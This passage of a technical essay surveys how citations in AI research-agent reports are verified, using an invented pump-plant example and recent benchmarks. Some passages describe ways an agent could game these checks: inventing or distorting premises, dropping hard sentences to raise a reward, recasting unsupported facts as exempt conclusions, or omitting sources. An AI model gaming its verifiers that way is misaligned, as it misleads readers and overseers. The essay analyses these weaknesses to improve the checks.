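3. A larger model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the content of all the pages cited for a claim and labels the claim "supported", "contradictory" or "insufficient".
4. The citation score is the share of cited claims that are supported.

Each claim counts once however many sources it cites, so the deduction would earn 1/1 if the judge accepted it. But the second step may drop a premise. The summarizer receives the claims and has instructions to keep anything that could support them, contradict them or provide context. Because it processes one page at a time, though, it may leave out the Lund closure, just as a passage search might. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being kept, both would be kept 64% of the time, and all the premises of a four-source claim 41% of the time.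 Giving the summarizer the other cited pages too, or skipping the summaries when the pages fit into the judge's input, could reduce this risk.

A pipeline can also check the sources together and then undo the benefit with a later rule. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gives its judge a packet of passages, and the judge returns an overall verdict, plus a stance and a confidence level for each passage. A program then accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the judge rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. This is a sensible guard against verdicts with no basis in the evidence. But if the judge correctly found that passages A and B together establish the claim and that neither supports it alone, the program would reject the verdict. The claim would pass only if the judge rated one passage as supporting it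 because of what it had read in the other.

### False acceptance and conflicting sources

It's unclear whether longer combined inputs lead verifiers to accept more unsupported claims. The 17.7% false acceptance rate in ALCE covers all sentences, regardless of how many passages they cite, and *ALiiCE* bases its argument about length on a single example.

Checking all the sources together could make a verifier either more or less likely to accept an unsupported claim. A longer input contains more text that happens to resemble the claim, so a verifier that relies on word overlap may wrongly accept it. Laban and colleagues' news example shows that an NLI model can miss an unsupported sentence when it processes whole documents. But a joint check also gives the verifier only one chance to make a mistake, instead of one per source. Which effect is larger probably depends on the verifier. A developer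 can test this by taking claims that annotators have rejected, adding unrelated pages to their cited sets, and seeing whether the acceptance rate rises.

Extra sources can also change the correct verdict. Suppose the agent cites A, B and G, a notice that the Lund plant reopened on April 10, 2025. B and G can't both be true. Under strict entailment, a set of texts that can't all be true entails every claim, so the deduction would still pass. A useful verifier should instead report that the sources contradict each other. ALCE's verifier can't do this because it outputs only 1 or 0. Li and colleagues leave contradictions for future work.

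*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses another rule for conflicting sources, which requires a verdict of "conflicting evidence" when the judge rates passages in opposite directions. This would work if one source said that the company made X200 pumps in April and another said that it didn't. It may not work here, because neither B nor G mentions the X200, and neither supports or refutes the deduction on its own. Their conflict matters only when the judge combines them with A.

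## Splitting a claim and checking the step that joins its parts

A joint check returns one verdict on a claim, so if the verdict is "not supported", a developer can't tell whether the agent misread a page or read every page correctly and drew a bad conclusion. Splitting the claim into smaller facts gives a more detailed result, but it can lose the connection between the facts. A pipeline can instead check whether the sources support the premises, then check separately whether the premises support the claim.

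### Atomic facts

An atomic fact is a short statement that contains one piece of information. In atomic decomposition, a language model rewrites a sentence as a list of such statements, and a verifier judges each one. FActScore, a well-known example from 2023, scores a text by the share of its atomic facts that a trusted source supports.

The table applies this to the pump claims. It assumes that a perfect verifier compares each fact with one source at a time, and that a claim passes if every fact does. The last claim restates the causal one without "probably".

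| Claim | Atomic facts | Result | Do the sources support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps and stayed closed from March to June 2025. | Lund makes all X200 pumps. Lund stayed closed from March to June 2025. | Accepted | Yes |
| The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025. | The same sentence | Rejected | Yes |
| The Lund plant's output rose 25% from 2023 to 2024. | The same sentence | Rejected | Yes |
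| There was a shortage of X200 pumps in July 2025 because the Lund plant had closed. | There was a shortage of X200 pumps in July 2025. The Lund plant had closed. | Accepted | No |

Like claim extraction, splitting helps only one of the three sound claims, the conjunction. In the last row, it causes a false acceptance. The sentence's main point is the causal link expressed by "because", but neither fact includes that link and no source states it. Splitting can also drop a "therefore" or a comparison. For example, "Lund made 500 pumps in 2024, more than any rival plant" passes if the list of facts mentions only the 500 pumps.

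A careful splitter would keep the link as a third fact, "The closure caused the shortage". But this is almost the whole claim, and it needs the same sources as before, so splitting has isolated the hard part without checking it. And if the pipeline averages over facts, an unsupported link lowers the score only a little. The causal claim scores 2/3, while the sound deduction scores 0/1.

A pipeline can detect a lost link by checking whether the listed facts together entail the original sentence. Lund's role and its closure together entail the conjunction, but a closure and a shortage don't entail that one caused the other, so the list for the causal claim is incomplete. The same test would work for the deduction if the agent supplied its premises, which a splitter can't find in the sentence.

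### False claims built from true observations

Verifiers can also miss a faulty connection between a claim's parts when they see the whole claim. *When Verification Fails* measures this with "compositionally infeasible" claims, in which the most prominent part is true but the claim combines the evidence incorrectly. Most benchmarks don't test for this. Their false claims usually come from changing one obvious element, such as a number or a label, so a verifier can do well by checking only the most prominent part.

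The new claims came from this procedure:

1. Start with a true claim from an existing benchmark, along with its evidence, which is a clinical trial report, a table or a chart.
2. GPT-5-mini lists five observations that the evidence states directly. It then writes three statements that each combine at least two observations, and three conclusions that each combine at least two of those statements.
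3. GPT-5-mini corrupts one of the combined statements or conclusions, leaves all the observations intact and writes a false claim based on the result.
4. One of the researchers removes claims that are ambiguous or happen to be true. This left 583 of 685.

In one example, a chart shows that a model beats a baseline by about 0.15 at one noise level. The false claim is that the model keeps a similar lead across most of the noise levels. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it applies the 25% rise in Lund's total output to the X200.

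All eight commercial models accepted these claims more often than the benchmarks' ordinary false claims, for all three kinds of evidence. The table gives false acceptance rates for four of the models, with the rate for ordinary false claims before each arrow and the rate for the new claims after it.

| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% → 11.3% | 7.0% → 9.0% | 7.5% → 12.3% |
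| GPT-5-mini | 8.9% → 15.3% | 8.0% → 17.5% | 15.5% → 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% → 13.8% | 7.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4% → 26.1% | 11.0% → 26.0% | 12.7% → 39.4% |

Across all eight models, the average increase was about 9 points for trial reports, 8 for tables and 13 for charts. With about 200 claims of each kind, chance could easily explain GPT-5.4's 2-point increase on tables, but it can't explain an increase in all 24 combinations of model and claim type. The more resistant models also rejected more true claims. GPT-5.4 rejected 44% of the true claims about charts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 47%, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

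The paper then tested whether better instructions help Gemini 3.0 Flash. A lenient prompt told the model not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing, and a strict prompt told it to accept only what the evidence explicitly supported. Two more prompts had the model split the claim into subclaims before applying one of these rules. Splitting made the lenient rule more lenient and the strict rule stricter. The strict rule with splitting caught the most false claims, but it also rejected more true ones. The prompts changed how readily the model accepted claims, without making it much better at telling true from false. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on compositional examples likewise made it reject more claims, both true and false.

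This experiment only partly tests atomic decomposition, because one model wrote the subclaims and judged them in a single response. A pipeline that sends each fact to a separate verifier call would probably do worse when splitting the claim loses the link between its parts, since no call would include the whole claim.

Each claim in the study also has only one source, and some of the false claims may not require combining evidence. In the paper's clinical example, the trial admits only Japanese women, and the false claim says that women can enroll regardless of ethnic background. A verifier can refute this from one line of the eligibility criteria. The results therefore include both failures to combine evidence and failures to notice a less prominent detail.

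### Premises first, then the inference

In a two-stage check, the agent submits its argument along with the claim. For the deduction, it would write:

- **Premise 1:** The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps. (Source A)
- **Premise 2:** The Lund plant stayed closed from March to June 2025. (Source B)
- **Inference:** deduction
- **Claim:** The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025.

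The verifier compares each premise with its own source. It then judges the claim against the premises alone, without the web pages. In the pseudocode, `supports(text, statement)` is one call to the verifier:

```
check(claim):
    for each premise of claim:
        if premise cites a source:
            ok = supports(source, premise)
        else if premise has premises of its own:
            ok = check(premise)
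        else:
            ok = false
        if not ok: return false
    return supports(all premises together, claim)
```

A restatement has no separate premises, so it still gets an ordinary single-source check. Naming the kind of inference helps the pipeline choose a test. For example, a program can recalculate a percentage, but a causal explanation needs a judge, and someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Some developers avoid that decision by exempting reasoning sentences from citation checks.

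With a perfect verifier and strict entailment, this procedure never accepts a claim that a joint check should reject. If A entails premise 1, B entails premise 2, and the premises together entail the claim, then A and B together entail the claim. The procedure also accepts every claim that a joint check should accept, if the agent picks suitable premises. In the extreme case, the agent could use the full text of each source as a premise.

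The procedure also shows the agent whether it misread its sources or reasoned badly from them. For "Output of X200 pumps rose 25%", the agent could offer A, C and D as premises. All three would pass, but the inference would fail because the figures cover every model.

Checking premises also makes it easier to search for passages. A search based on the deduction may miss B, but one based on premise 2 should find it, because premise 2 repeats B. The method adds little computation, because the verifier reads each page once, as it would for a single joint verdict, and the final call is short. A developer can find out which premises matter by removing them one at a time from a list of a few dozen words.

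Checking a conclusion against several premises is older than research agents. Lai and colleagues gave annotators the same task as the final call in the pseudocode in 2017, with photo captions as the premises. Longer arguments need several such steps. The EntailmentBank dataset, introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi et al., 2021), arranges these steps as trees. Basic science facts are at the bottom, each statement above them follows from the ones directly below it, and the statement at the top answers a question.

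Suppose that a source H says that the company ships every X200 pump in the month it makes it. The agent can then build a tree with two steps:

- The company shipped no X200 pumps in April 2025.
  - The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025.
    - The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps. (A)
    - The Lund plant stayed closed from March to June 2025. (B)
  - The company ships every X200 pump in the month it makes it. (H)

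The facts at the bottom of an EntailmentBank tree come from a prepared collection, but a research agent has to write its own, so the pseudocode also compares those facts with their sources. The reward in *Chaining the Evidence* includes a related test of whether the supported facts connect to the final answer.

*When Verification Fails* offers some indirect evidence that intermediate steps help a verifier. The eight models didn't consistently catch more of the false claims when they also received the list of observations, but adding the statements that combined the observations helped. With the conclusions as well, the models caught nearly all the false claims about trial reports and tables. So the main difficulty was combining the facts rather than finding them. But the added statements were the uncorrupted versions, and the conclusions largely reduced the task to spotting a difference between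 two sentences. An agent's own intermediate steps may be wrong, so the verifier would have to check those too.

### Length, invented premises and long chains

Writing out the premises makes a report longer. The deduction has nine words, and its two premises add another 20. For an average over 30 plants, the agent would need 30 premises. It could keep them in a record attached to the claim, for readers who want to check it.

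The record can be shorter if it points to sentences in the sources instead of restating them. A program then only has to confirm that each sentence is on the cited page. But a sentence like "It stayed closed until June" doesn't identify the plant, so the agent has to reword it or quote more of the page, and the verifier has to check any rewording.

A more serious problem is that an agent can invent any premise its conclusion needs. Suppose it adds "X200 pumps made up the same share of Lund's output in both years". The claim that X200 output rose 25% now follows, but no source supports the new premise. An agent can make any inference valid by adding a premise of the form "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". Checking the inference is therefore useless unless the check on the premises is strict.

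A slightly distorted premise is harder to catch than an invented one. "The Lund plant made 400 X200 pumps in 2023" differs from source C only in naming the model, so a lenient verifier might accept it. If the agent changes D in the same way, the arithmetic is correct and the verifier accepts the claim. Training could reinforce such distortions if they earn more reward than accurate premises. Using exact source sentences as premises would prevent this, at least where the sentences make sense on their own.

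Some premises are too obvious to cite, such as the deduction's assumption that a closed plant makes no pumps. The pseudocode rejects any premise without a source, so the agent has to leave this one unstated and rely on the verifier to supply it. Alternatively, developers could let the agent mark a premise as background knowledge and have a judge decide whether an ordinary reader would accept it. They would need to monitor which premises the agent marks this way.

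Splitting can also cause more sound claims to be rejected, because each one now has to pass several checks. If the verifier wrongly rejects a fraction f of the correct items it checks, and its mistakes are independent, a sound claim with k premises and one inference passes with probability (1 − f)^(k + 1). The next table uses f = 5%.

| Structure of the argument | Checks | Chance of wrongly rejecting a sound claim |
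|---|---|---|
| Two premises, one inference | 3 | 14% |
| Five premises, one inference | 6 | 26% |
| Seven premises, combined two at a time | 13 | 49% |

The ALCE verifier, which gives a single joint verdict, wrongly rejected about 13% of supported sentences. To do better on claims with two premises, a two-stage check would need an error rate below about 5% per check, assuming the joint verifier did equally well on deductions. This seems achievable for premises that closely follow their sources, but may be harder for the inference. False acceptances become less likely, because an unsound argument is accepted only if every check that should reject it wrongly passes it.

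Uncertainty in the sources adds up as well. Even if every inference is strictly valid, three premises that are each 95% likely to be true guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 85% likely. An agent that builds on this conclusion as if it were certain will become overconfident. It would do better to qualify the conclusion with a word like "probably" and to check each intermediate conclusion before using it in the next step.

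### Labels for the kind of support

A simpler way to record the reasoning is to label how each source supports a sentence. Zhu and colleagues use four labels in the TROVE dataset. Quotation means the sentence copies all or part of a source sentence, compression means it paraphrases or summarizes the source, and inference means it follows logically from one or more source sentences. The fourth label, "others", covers cases such as contradiction.

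Labels could help a pipeline choose the right check. A program could confirm a quotation by matching the text, a verifier could compare a compression with its source, and an inference could go through the two-stage check. But each label applies to a single link between a sentence and a source sentence, so the labels don't record that the deduction needs both A and B. It would have an inference link to each, and so would a sentence that follows from either source on its own.

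The labels are also hard for people and models to apply. Annotator agreement on the relation ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with passage search, GPT-4o correctly labeled only 299 of 672 inference links and mislabeled 311 as compression. A pipeline that relied on its labels would send nearly half of the inferences to a check meant for paraphrases. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the line between a summary and a conclusion would still be unclear.

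Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to write such labels as it answers. After each sentence, the model adds a tag that lists the supporting source sentences and labels each relation as quotation, compression or inference. For training and testing, they built a dataset, ReFInE, from an existing collection of long answers based on several documents. GPT-4o proposed the links, and three experts checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the labels were right. The experts could accept conclusions that combined facts from different documents.

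Wei and colleagues report that ReFInE has 12,540 instances for fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. But they also count 11,467 tags, at an average of 3.96 per answer, which suggests only about 2,900 answers. The instance counts may refer to individual links, of which there are about 22,000.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the reference answers and then trained it with GRPO. The reward is a weighted sum of two scores:

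- **Similarity:** For each sentence the model writes, a program finds the closest sentence in the reference answer. If the two are similar enough in meaning, the score is their ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words they share in the same order. Otherwise it is 0. The program averages over the model's sentences.
- **Provenance:** For each reference sentence, the program finds the model's closest sentence and compares their links. A link counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the relation all match. The score is the F1 of the links, which balances the share of the model's links that are correct against the share of the reference links that it found. It is 0 if the two sentences aren't similar enough. The program averages over the reference sentences.

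Suppose the reference answer contains the pump deduction, with inference links to A and B. If the model cites both but labels B as compression, one of its two links is correct and it has found one of the two reference links, so F1 is 0.5. If it leaves out B, its only link is correct and F1 rises to 0.67. If it cites the newspaper report F instead of B, F1 is again 0.5, although F reports the same closure.

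Both scores depend on a reference answer that already contains the right conclusions and links, and neither measures whether the sources support the sentence. Open-ended research questions don't usually come with a reference answer. A sound conclusion missing from the reference answer would add nothing to the model's provenance score and would probably lower its similarity score.

The researchers also trained the model with each reward alone. The judge score in the last column is a language model's overall rating, out of 5.

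| Training | ROUGE-L | Provenance F1 | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.1 | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 57.3 | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then the provenance reward | 38.7 | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning, then the similarity reward | 36.9 | 24.7 | 2.20 |

Training with both rewards raised the judge score but barely changed provenance F1. More surprisingly, training on similarity alone made the answers much less similar to the references. The similarity reward may have encouraged omission here too. It averages over the sentences the model writes, so the model can raise its score by dropping those that are hard to match. The shorter answers would then have less in common with the full reference.

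Wei and colleagues also report a gap between quoting and inferring. Three people rated the links in 200 answers from each model on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

They conclude that models quote well but struggle with inference. But the scoring rule makes this hard to judge. If the reference answer uses a relation and the model's answer doesn't, the model gets 0 for that relation. A model that made the pump deduction correctly and cited both sources would get 0 for inference if it labeled both links as compression. GPT-4o made this mistake with 46% of the inference links in TROVE, so mislabeling could account for much of the gap. A model would also get 0 if it answered the question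 well without drawing the conclusion in the reference.

The instructions define all three relations, but their worked example contains only quotation and compression links, which may have widened the gap for models without special training. A fairer comparison would use only sentences that express the same conclusion as the reference and score the choice of sources separately from the label.

### Auditing the logic of a report

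*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent produce a graph of a whole report's reasoning alongside the text. The graph has nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims, and labels each step as deduction, induction or synthesis. This is close to an entailment tree. The paper also proposes running validation while the agent writes, because a later check can't recover missing reasoning and comes too late to stop errors from building up.

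Their scoring formulas don't make full use of the graph. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to sources, and the deduction gets full marks on it. But provenance soundness is the share of claim-source pairs in which the source alone entails the claim, so the deduction scores 0/2. The graph contains the reasoning step that joins A and B, so this metric could instead test whether all the inputs to a step together entail its result.

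A third metric, audit effort, is the time an expert needs to verify a claim. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it by counting the steps and sources behind the claim. This count is a sensible guide to the reader's work, but using it as a penalty in training would favor restatements, which have the fewest steps and sources.

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reasoning without a graph. It compares two reports on the same question along eight dimensions, including whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the conclusions are suitably qualified. One dimension covers warrants, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the principles that connect evidence to a conclusion. In the pump deduction, the warrant might be that a company can't make pumps at a closed plant. The reports that lost these comparisons had three recurring faults: missing or implicit warrants,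 claims that contradicted each other, and smooth transitions that hid weak connections.

People can judge warrants fairly consistently, with annotator agreement of 0.73 on the same kind of scale as for TROVE's labels. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model, LogicJudge, to make the comparisons. It picked the same overall winner as the human experts in 73% to 75% of cases, compared with 63% to 72% for GPT-5. A case counted as a match only if the model picked the experts' winner with the reports presented in both orders.

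These judges can't replace a citation check. They pick which of two reports argues better but don't assess whether a particular inference is valid. The benchmark also excludes factual accuracy by design, so a report with invented premises could win if its reasoning is clear.

The benchmark also exposed a weakness in the judges that matters for any check of an inference. Zhao and colleagues took 300 cases and damaged one aspect of a report's logic to see whether judges would still prefer that report. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was unusually likely to do so when the damage affected warrants or the connections between neighboring statements. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overlook such gaps because they fill in the missing link themselves.

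A verifier in a two-stage check could do the same. Given only the premise that Lund was closed, it might assume that Lund is the only X200 plant and accept the deduction. Removing one premise at a time would expose this. Invented companies suit the test because the model can't know from memory how many plants they have.

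## Which inferences should count as supported

A verifier needs a rule for how far a claim may go beyond its sources, even if it never misses a gap in an argument. A strict standard requires one of the sources to state the claim, while a permissive standard requires only that a careful reader could infer it from the sources. Developers choose one of these standards, or something in between, whenever they write a verifier's instructions.

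### The case for the strict standard

Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from combining sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. Editors can write "A and B, therefore, C" only if a reliable source has already published the same argument about the same topic. The rule also covers combining separate passages of a single source.

An example in the policy shows why implications matter. According to one sentence, the United Nations aims to maintain peace, but there have been 160 wars since its creation. According to another, it has the same aim, and there have been only 160 wars. A check for union coverage would accept both sentences, which use the same two facts, although the first suggests that the organization has failed and the second that it has succeeded.

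The strict standard also guards against errors that readers overlook. *DeepFact* had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, with hidden test items mixed in. About four-fifths of the test items were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error, such as merging separate findings into a misleading claim or generalizing too far. The specialists judged only 60.8% correctly. Someone who called every item unsupported would have scored about 80%, so the specialists probably accepted many of the altered sentences. But some errors were simpler, such as false references, and the results don't show how often the specialists missed wrongly merged findings.

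*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced mistakes through three research systems in which several agents pass information to each other. Summaries of a single document had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third, summaries of several documents had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. These systems may go wrong when they combine documents, but different models wrote the summaries, and a judge model that rejected sound claims drawn from several documents would have produced a similar pattern.

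Restatements are also quicker to verify. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 crowd workers rate seven systems' answers to 480 questions. One system only listed passages from sources. The last one in the table wrote its answer first and then looked for citations. The seventh was Google's Gemini.

| Kind of answer | Relation to the cited text | Average words | Citations per cited sentence |
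|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Repeats it word for word | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | Gives the same information in other words | 60 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | Follows from it, but may omit details or draw conclusions | 33 | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | May add claims without citations | 38 | 1.75 |
| Abstractive, citations added afterward | May add claims without citations | 34 | 3.14 |

Between the listed passages and the answers with citations added afterward, perceived usefulness rose by about 200%. The share of sentences that their citations fully supported fell by more than half, to 43.4%. People took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did with quoted answers. (The usefulness ratings ran from 1 to 3, so an average rating can't rise by more than 200%. The percentage may refer to a rescaled score.)

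These 2024 results often fairly describe what readers give up for a smoother answer, but they are less informative about inference. The systems with the lowest support could add facts without a source or attached citations later. Only 15.0% of sentences in Gemini's answers had full support, more than 80% below the figure for entailed answers. Entailed answers must therefore have had full support for at least 75% of their sentences, even though they could draw conclusions. Merely rewording the quotations also made sentences take over 40% longer to check.

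### The case for allowing inference

People often ask a question because no source answers it directly. One question in the study by Worledge and colleagues was whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted answer named both directors and described one as Argentine and the other as British, but didn't answer the question. The entailed answer began with "No". Of 40 quoted answers to such multi-step questions that were rated below the top for usefulness, 21 gave the premises without the conclusion. For other kinds of question, the share was 8% to 10%. Allowing conclusions made the answers to multi-step questions more useful, but paraphrasing didn't.

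These ratings measure how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was correct. Still, a reader who gets only premises has to draw the conclusion alone and may get it wrong. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for lawyers who will build the argument themselves, and paraphrased or entailed answers for users who need the information transformed, such as a patient who wants to understand a medical record.

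Wikipedia can manage without new inferences because other people publish them. Under its no original research policy, the encyclopedia is a tertiary source, which summarizes existing work, and editors should take analysis from secondary sources, such as a review article that analyzes research papers. Those secondary sources could not exist if nobody were allowed to combine sources until somebody else had done so. Someone who asks an agent to assess a company's supply problems wants something closer to the review article than to an encyclopedia entry.

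Analysis is also a weak point of current reports. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 50 expert-level report tasks. A judge model with guidance from experts gave five deep research systems 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10 for analytical soundness and more than 7 for format and style. A citation check that rejects sound inferences would discourage agents from doing the analysis they most need to improve.

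### Four pump claims under three standards

The next table applies Wikipedia's rule, strict entailment and the looser "most likely true" sense of entailment to the pump claims.

| Claim | Wikipedia's rule | Strict entailment | Loose entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: Lund makes all X200 pumps and stayed closed from March to June 2025. | Allowed, unless the pairing implies something more | Supported | Supported |
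| Deduction: The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025. | Barred | Supported | Supported |
| Aggregation: Lund's output rose 25% from 2023 to 2024. | Allowed as a routine calculation | Supported | Supported |
| Causal inference: The closure probably caused the X200 shortage of July 2025. | Barred | Not supported | Supported, for many readers |

An editor could object even to the conjunction under Wikipedia's rule, because putting its two halves side by side implies that X200 production stopped for four months, which no source states. The sentences about the United Nations are open to the same objection.

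Routine calculations include adding numbers, converting units and working out someone's age. Editors have to agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly. They also shouldn't compare statistics from sources with different methods. If C counted the pumps that Lund assembled in 2023 and D counted those it shipped in 2024, the claim of a 25% rise would not follow, even though the arithmetic would be correct.

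It is hard to find a logical reason to allow the aggregation but not the deduction. The deduction can even be written as a sum, since X200 output in April equals Lund's output plus every other plant's, or 0 + 0 = 0. In practice, we trust arithmetic because two people who do the same sum should get the same answer, and if they don't, they can find the mistake. That is equally true of a deduction from two short premises, but less true as the chain of reasoning grows or when a premise contains a vague word. If "closed" meant only that Lund was closed to visitors, the deduction would fail.

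A citation check could therefore accept both claims under the same rule if the report cites every premise and the conclusion follows without guesswork. The causal inference needs a different test because other explanations remain possible even when everyone agrees about A, B and E.

### What "probably" and "consistent with" require

The wording of a causal claim changes what its sources have to show:

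| Wording | What the sources have to show | Do A, B and E show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The closure caused the shortage. | There would have been no shortage without the closure. | No |
| The closure probably caused the shortage. | The closure is more likely than not to have caused it. | Only with assumptions about stocks and other causes |
| The closure may have contributed to the shortage. | There is a plausible way for it to have done so. | Yes |
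| The shortage is consistent with the closure. | Both could have happened. | Yes |
| There was a shortage in the month after the closure ended. | The dates of both events. | Yes |

"Probably" is weaker than "caused", but it still means more likely than not. Suppose the company runs short of X200 pumps in 5% of Julys in ordinary years and in 60% of Julys after a four-month closure. If the two kinds of year are otherwise alike and closures never prevent shortages, closures cause (60 − 5)/60, or about 92%, of the shortages that follow them, so "probably" would be cautious. But if the company keeps large stocks, a closure might raise the risk only from 5% to 8%. The share would then be (8 − 5)/8, or about 38%, and "probably" would be wrong.

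A, B and E could be true in either case. A reader who accepts the causal claim assumes that stocks were small, which is reasonable for many companies but isn't in the sources. An agent could strengthen the claim by checking how many X200 pumps were in the warehouse in March and whether orders had jumped.

"Consistent with" has the opposite problem: it is so easy to support that readers learn very little from it. The shortage is also consistent with a jump in orders or a supplier running out of seals. Yet many readers will take the phrase as a hint that the closure caused the shortage. If a check tests only the literal meaning, an agent can suggest a cause without supporting it. To prevent this, the judge would have to consider what an ordinary reader would take the sentence to mean, as Wikipedia's editors do when they ask what a sentence implies.

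### Leaving reasoning out of the score

Some evaluators don't check inferences at all, so they don't have to choose a standard. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuRGAT, a benchmark for cited answers about videos, audio and charts. Before checking citations, MuRGAT uses a model to discard sentences whose content can't be observed directly in the input, including conclusions that begin with "Therefore". Wan and colleagues do this to avoid penalizing reasoning that has no direct evidence, or rewarding unnecessary citations for it.

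The remaining sentences get a score equal to coverage times attribution. Coverage is the share of these sentences that have a citation. Attribution combines citation recall and precision, which are defined much as in ALCE but per fact instead of per sentence. The deduction would lose no points for combining sources if the filter discarded it.

But an unsupported fact also wouldn't lower the score if it looked like reasoning. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each containing one fact with one citation, and the evidence supports nine of them. Coverage is 1 and attribution is 0.9, so the score is 0.9. If the model rewrites the unsupported sentence as a conclusion and the filter discards it, the score rises to 1. An agent writing about the pump company could add, "The closure therefore led the company to lose its largest customer", even though none of its sources mentions a customer.

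The filter also misclassifies ordinary sentences. On 580 human-labeled sentences, the best version reached a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, so its error rate averaged about 16% across the two classes. It checked some reasoning as if it were fact and exempted some facts as if they were reasoning.

Hirsch and colleagues adapted a prompt from LongCite, an earlier project on citations for long documents. The adapted prompt has a similar exemption for any sentence that is "reasoning or inference derived from previous information" in the response. Whether the deduction is exempt therefore depends on how the report is laid out. If the report has already stated that Lund makes all X200 pumps and that Lund was closed, the prompt exempts the deduction. If the deduction appears on its own with citations to A and B, the judge has no clear reason to exempt it.

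The judge that applies this prompt is given the response but not the sources, so it can be used to check whether a sentence looks like a conclusion, but not whether the premises are true. A safer method would be to treat the earlier sentences as premises and check the conclusion in two stages.

### Tracing a claim to earlier citations

Han and colleagues try to recover the missing citations instead. They sort claims into six types and verify the first three:

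| Type | Description | Verified? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Has no citation, but relies on one in the same section or paragraph | Yes |
| C | Has no citation, but relies on one in an earlier section or paragraph | Yes |
| D | Introduces or recaps other material | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge or an opinion | No |
| F | Makes a specific claim with no identifiable source | No |

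For types B and C, a model looks for earlier sentences that the claim depends on and borrows their citations. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences that s depends on, the candidate sources for s are:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ the union of C(k) for every sentence k in R(s)

Suppose a report states that Lund makes all X200 pumps, citing A, and then that Lund was closed, citing B. The next sentence, s, draws the deduction from these two without a citation. C(s) is empty, but R(s) contains the first two sentences, so V(s) = {A, B}, which is exactly the set of sources the verifier needs.

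Han and colleagues call the method robust to wrong dependencies because a borrowed citation counts only if the verifier finds that it supports the claim. This protects against adding an irrelevant source but not against missing a premise. If the model finds only the sentence about the closure, V(s) = {B}, and a correct verifier will reject the deduction. The formula also covers only one step, so if a conclusion depends on another uncited conclusion, the model must also list the sentences behind that one for their citations to be borrowed.

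A checker that finds both sources may still not check the claim against them together. To save money, Han and colleagues verify claims in groups that share a web page. A claim that needs sources A and B would belong to two groups, and if the verifier reads one page at a time, each verdict would be based on only one of the two premises.

In their own example, one sentence reports that solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories and cites a source. A later sentence predicts that the improvement will reduce the land needed for solar farms, and back-tracking assigns it the same citation. If that source covers only laboratory results, it supplies a premise for the prediction but doesn't state the prediction itself. A strict verifier could then reject the prediction even though back-tracking had found the right source.

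The boundary between verified and exempt claims is also unclear. In the version of the prompt that Hirsch and colleagues print, type E includes the "author's own findings", but a warning excludes the report's conclusions and findings. This helps guard against unsupported facts presented as analysis. But the model has to distinguish the author's own findings from the report's, even though the author normally writes the report's findings.

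On human-labeled claims, the model Han and colleagues chose for this task had an F1 score of 67.5% for sorting claims into the six types and 79.0% for deciding whether a claim should be verified. A larger model reached only 80.8% on the second task. An agent can also avoid verification by giving no source, because type F claims don't reach the verifier. A developer using the method would need a separate penalty for type F claims.

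### Checking against the wider literature

*DeepFact* checks claims against sources beyond the report's citations. Its verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches the web and summarizes the documents it finds. It then queries each document for further details and repeats the search if the evidence is insufficient. A check limited to A and B would accept the pump deduction, but this search might find G, the notice that Lund reopened on April 10, even if the agent had never cited it.

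On 621 claims from research reports, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 reached 83.4% accuracy. The best conventional fact-checker got 58.5%, and the best research agent adapted for the task got 69.1%. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%.

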